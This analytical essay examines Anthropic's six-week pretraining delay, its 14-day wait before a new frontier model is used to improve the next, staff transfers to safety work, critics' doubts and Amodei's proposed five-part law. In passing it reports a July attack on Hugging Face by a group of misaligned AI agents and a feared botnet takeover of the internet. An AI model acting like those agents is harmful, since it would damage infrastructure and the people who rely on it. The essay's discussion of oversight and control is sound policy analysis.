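| General release of new frontier models on hold | Misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model delayed | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls | During that work |

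Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Customers won't notice the pretraining delay until the resulting model would have gone on sale. The release hold affects them sooner, because it applies to models Anthropic has already built.

A developer has good reason to do security and alignment work before pretraining starts, because thieves can take the weights as soon as they are valuable, and a developer that later finds a fault in its training data may have to repeat an expensive run. Anthropic was revising its training data and the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning, according to a Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Misuse classifiers can wait because they matter only once outsiders can use the model. Anthropic continued smaller internal research during the delay, so it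 was still learning how to build better models.

The company had also already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were following, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though outsiders can't tell from this total how many of the flaws could have exposed the weights.

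The transfers may slow Anthropic more than the postponed start does. A company can make up six weeks by training faster in January, but it can't easily replace experienced researchers who have left a project. The transfers are also a better sign that the company intends to use the time, since a delay would achieve little if everyone carried on with their old work.

### Acting without an incident

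Amodei wrote that the training delay was not caused by a security incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for acting early. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face in July had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do.

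The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that a group with the same motives and more skill could do far more, and that such skill might be only six to 12 months away. He thought the agents might then take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had been its own.

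The agents had already shown the misbehaviour, so Amodei only had to extrapolate how capable they would become. His forecast of six to 12 months is still a personal estimate, and developers have often been wrong about when a danger would arrive.

Amodei also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have had nothing suitable for studying those problems. With current models, they have plenty of material. He believed that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. A useful test for a developer considering a delay is whether anyone can say how they would use the extra time, since it has little value otherwise.

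Amodei continued to reject a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose large benefits, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, including China. If Amodei would still oppose it, his worry about authoritarian states isn't what decides the matter for him.

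### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic is also trying out a new 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in ability, with similar exemptions. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

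The rule is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei says models can't yet do this but may be able to soon. The wait gives people time to study a new model before they rely on it to shape the next one. If the model is misaligned, it has fewer chances to pass the misalignment on to later models.

The wait slows research more when model generations are closer together. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given. If generations are four months apart, a 14-day wait covers about 11% of the interval and makes little difference. But if AI systems began to produce a new generation every few weeks, the wait would significantly limit research, because each model would go unused for 14 days before it could help with the next.

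The table shows the limit each wait would set if every generation depended on help from the one before. The last column uses the mathematician Olle Häggström's assumption that extremely powerful AI might arrive six generations after full self-improvement starts.

| Length of wait | Most generations possible in a year | Total waiting over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 84 days |
| 60 days | 6 | about 12 months |
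| 90 days | 4 | about 18 months |

Only the proposed legal wait comes close to the "year or two" that Amodei said would make a large difference. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 km/h but ought to stop. After reading the new essay, he decided 85 km/h would have been fairer than 50 km/h.

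Fourteen days is very short as a limit on full self-improvement. The wait is more useful as practice, because Anthropic can learn which research the rule interrupts and how its staff try to get around it. It is also much longer than the 24-hour alignment review Anthropic held before its staff began using Mythos Preview in February, although that review covered all internal use and the new wait covers only one kind.

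The exemption will be the hardest part to enforce. A tool that helps researchers find mistakes in training code may improve both a model's alignment and its abilities. If Anthropic's staff classify their own work, they will be tempted to call it safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but that he does not commit Anthropic to having anyone check the 14 days or to publishing a record of what the model was used for. A log of every computing job that used the new model, open to an outside evaluator, would make evasion much harder.

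### Whether the delay is real

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin the run. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. Another replied that if Amodei were using a public announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose him.

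Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share listing, filed on 26 October, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Companies face legal penalties for false statements to investors, so the prospectus is better evidence of a delay than the chance that a whistleblower would expose a false claim. For the same reason, Tech Trenches, one of the announcement's harshest critics, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But Anthropic didn't say in the prospectus whether the run would otherwise have started in November, or whether its engineers were ready for it.

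Critics drew another complaint from the same document. Before the listing, Anthropic described the delay to investors as a business risk that could lose it revenue and ground to competitors. Afterwards, Amodei described it to the public as leadership on safety. These descriptions are compatible, because a safety measure can be expensive and a company selling shares has to disclose such costs. But Anthropic had disclosed the delay about a month before Amodei announced it, so he didn't decide on it in response to METR's 5 November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

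The announcement did not seem to hurt the company either. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. But index funds had to buy the shares at the close because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes, so it is unclear how investors valued the delay itself.

Some critics also pointed out that Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the listing. This is a fair objection to anyone who calls the measures a general halt, but a weaker one to Amodei, who wrote in September that pacing doesn't mean stopping training or technical progress. A delay to pretraining in November couldn't have affected models that were already finished. The release hold could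 have affected them, and Amodei says it pushed back some launches, but outsiders can't estimate what Anthropic gave up without knowing which models it held back.

Embedded evaluators could settle much of this. Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". If they can see the company's training schedules and computing cluster use, they could confirm when the run was due and when it starts. Mowshowitz thinks the access has fallen short of what was promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect and find the arrangement expensive and annoying. Amodei conceded in September that Anthropic chooses what its reports include. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report need not be complete. Letting evaluators publish the dates without Anthropic's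 approval would answer the objection better than another essay would.

### Whether six weeks is enough

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and Chinese companies are seldom more than six to 12 months behind them. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, so it could be a large commercial sacrifice.

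The delay is much smaller as a contribution to safety. Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference. If Anthropic made no progress during those weeks and then worked at double its old speed (METR's estimate) for the rest of the year, it would still make about 21 months of progress at the old rate within 12 months. The real effect is even smaller because other research continued.

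Beyond the number of weeks, Mowshowitz objects that even the best current safety practice is "woefully inadequate", so he takes little comfort in other companies copying it. He also worries that a company could satisfy an audit or a required risk report without becoming any safer, and he wants Anthropic to explain how either would force companies to improve safety. On that view, six weeks spent improving security is welcome but does not address the main problem, which is that nobody has shown how to align much more capable models.

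Still, six weeks can be enough for a company to finish moving its training to a restricted cluster, which would also better protect the weights of every later model. Alignment research has no clear point at which it is finished. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Whether it does will be more informative than the first six weeks, especially if a rival has released a stronger model by then.

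### Whether rivals will follow

Amodei answers the charge that a lone delay achieves nothing with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts job candidates, and he asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies, he says, then become more interested in the practice. According to Constantin, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had turned away companies controlled from China and held back Mythos, which he offered as evidence that it makes sacrifices for its principles.

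A company can attract recruits by publishing a safety technique while giving up little. Persuading rivals to copy a delay is harder, because each gains customers by refusing. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, also leads its competitors to do so, which may do more harm than its good example does good.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He argues that if AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and 60% when someone else does, dropping out is a bad bet. Those figures are guesses, but they help show what a short delay has to achieve. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 68% (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 60%). It falls to 60% if Anthropic drops out.

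Suppose that a six-week delay cuts Anthropic's chance of being first to 35%. That lowers the overall chance of success by one percentage point. The delay makes up for this if the extra work raises Anthropic's own chance of success from 80% to about 83%, or if its example makes rivals slightly more careful and raises theirs from 60% to about 61.5%. Even a modest influence on other companies could therefore justify a short delay, though not a long one. Falling behind reduces safety only if Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

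Competitors' early responses were mixed. In September, Sam Altman had agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would match the commitment on embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI had posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published a statement signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that people must remain in control, called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and asked every frontier developer to give up superintelligence rather than lose control of it. According to Tech Trenches, the statement contained no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement.

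Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay. These releases give Anthropic's customers alternatives during the hold, but they don't show how fast Google is training its next model.

### A law to make everyone wait

Amodei accepts that voluntary measures aren't enough, since one company that ignores them could endanger everybody. He wants Congress to require five things of frontier developers:

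1. They should assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when staff begin using it, as well as before release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders should test models, and officials should be able to block the release, training or internal use of one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators should work inside each company.
4. A much more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve the next.
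5. Officials should stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Another way to slow development would be to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei is open to this but prefers the fifth measure, according to Johnson, because it lets a company that builds better safeguards move ahead sooner, while a cap would make careful and careless companies wait equally long. The drawback of the fifth measure is that someone has to set the thresholds and judge the safeguards, which developers' own frameworks have handled worst. Amodei would give the job to an expert agency and proposes no figures himself, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

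Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The analyst Ben Thompson had similarly described the September plan as mostly a means of political control over AI.

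The danger is real, as Anthropic found in June when the government ordered it to cut off two models without giving a public standard. But officials already had the power to do that. A law that set out the grounds for blocking a model, the evidence required and a right of appeal could restrict them more than the present arrangement. Amodei asks for clear procedures, and how well they protected companies would depend on the text of the law. He and his company have also sent different signals about how much power officials should have. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing people in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt.

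The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Two days after the full text became public, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that part. In the November essay, Amodei argued that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide than the essay to what Anthropic wants. The more charitable reading is that the company changed its mind under criticism. Its next draft should show which reading is right.

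The complaint that the law would favour large firms is stronger for some duties than for others. Tests, audits and resident evaluators would cost a challenger a much larger share of its money than they would cost a company that has just raised $81 billion from its share sale. Anthropic's proposal in June would have exempted most challengers. It applied only to developers that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

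A mandatory wait is different because money can't shorten it. It would hold back the leading company most, since that company has the best new model to use, and would give the others time to catch up. A company just entering the frontier might suffer if it had planned to grow quickly by using its own models for research, but it could keep using older ones.

### Congress in January

Amodei published his second essay less than four weeks after midterm elections in which many voters had turned against AI and data centres. In September, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, had said that regulating AI would be a top priority if his party won a majority, which it did. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported growing calls for new restrictions.

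In September, the White House had already announced a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to accept independent scrutiny, and had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. The proposed wait had made much less progress by the end of November, as Amodei had named no sponsor or committee for it and published no bill text. The new Congress meets in January, when Anthropic also has to decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training.
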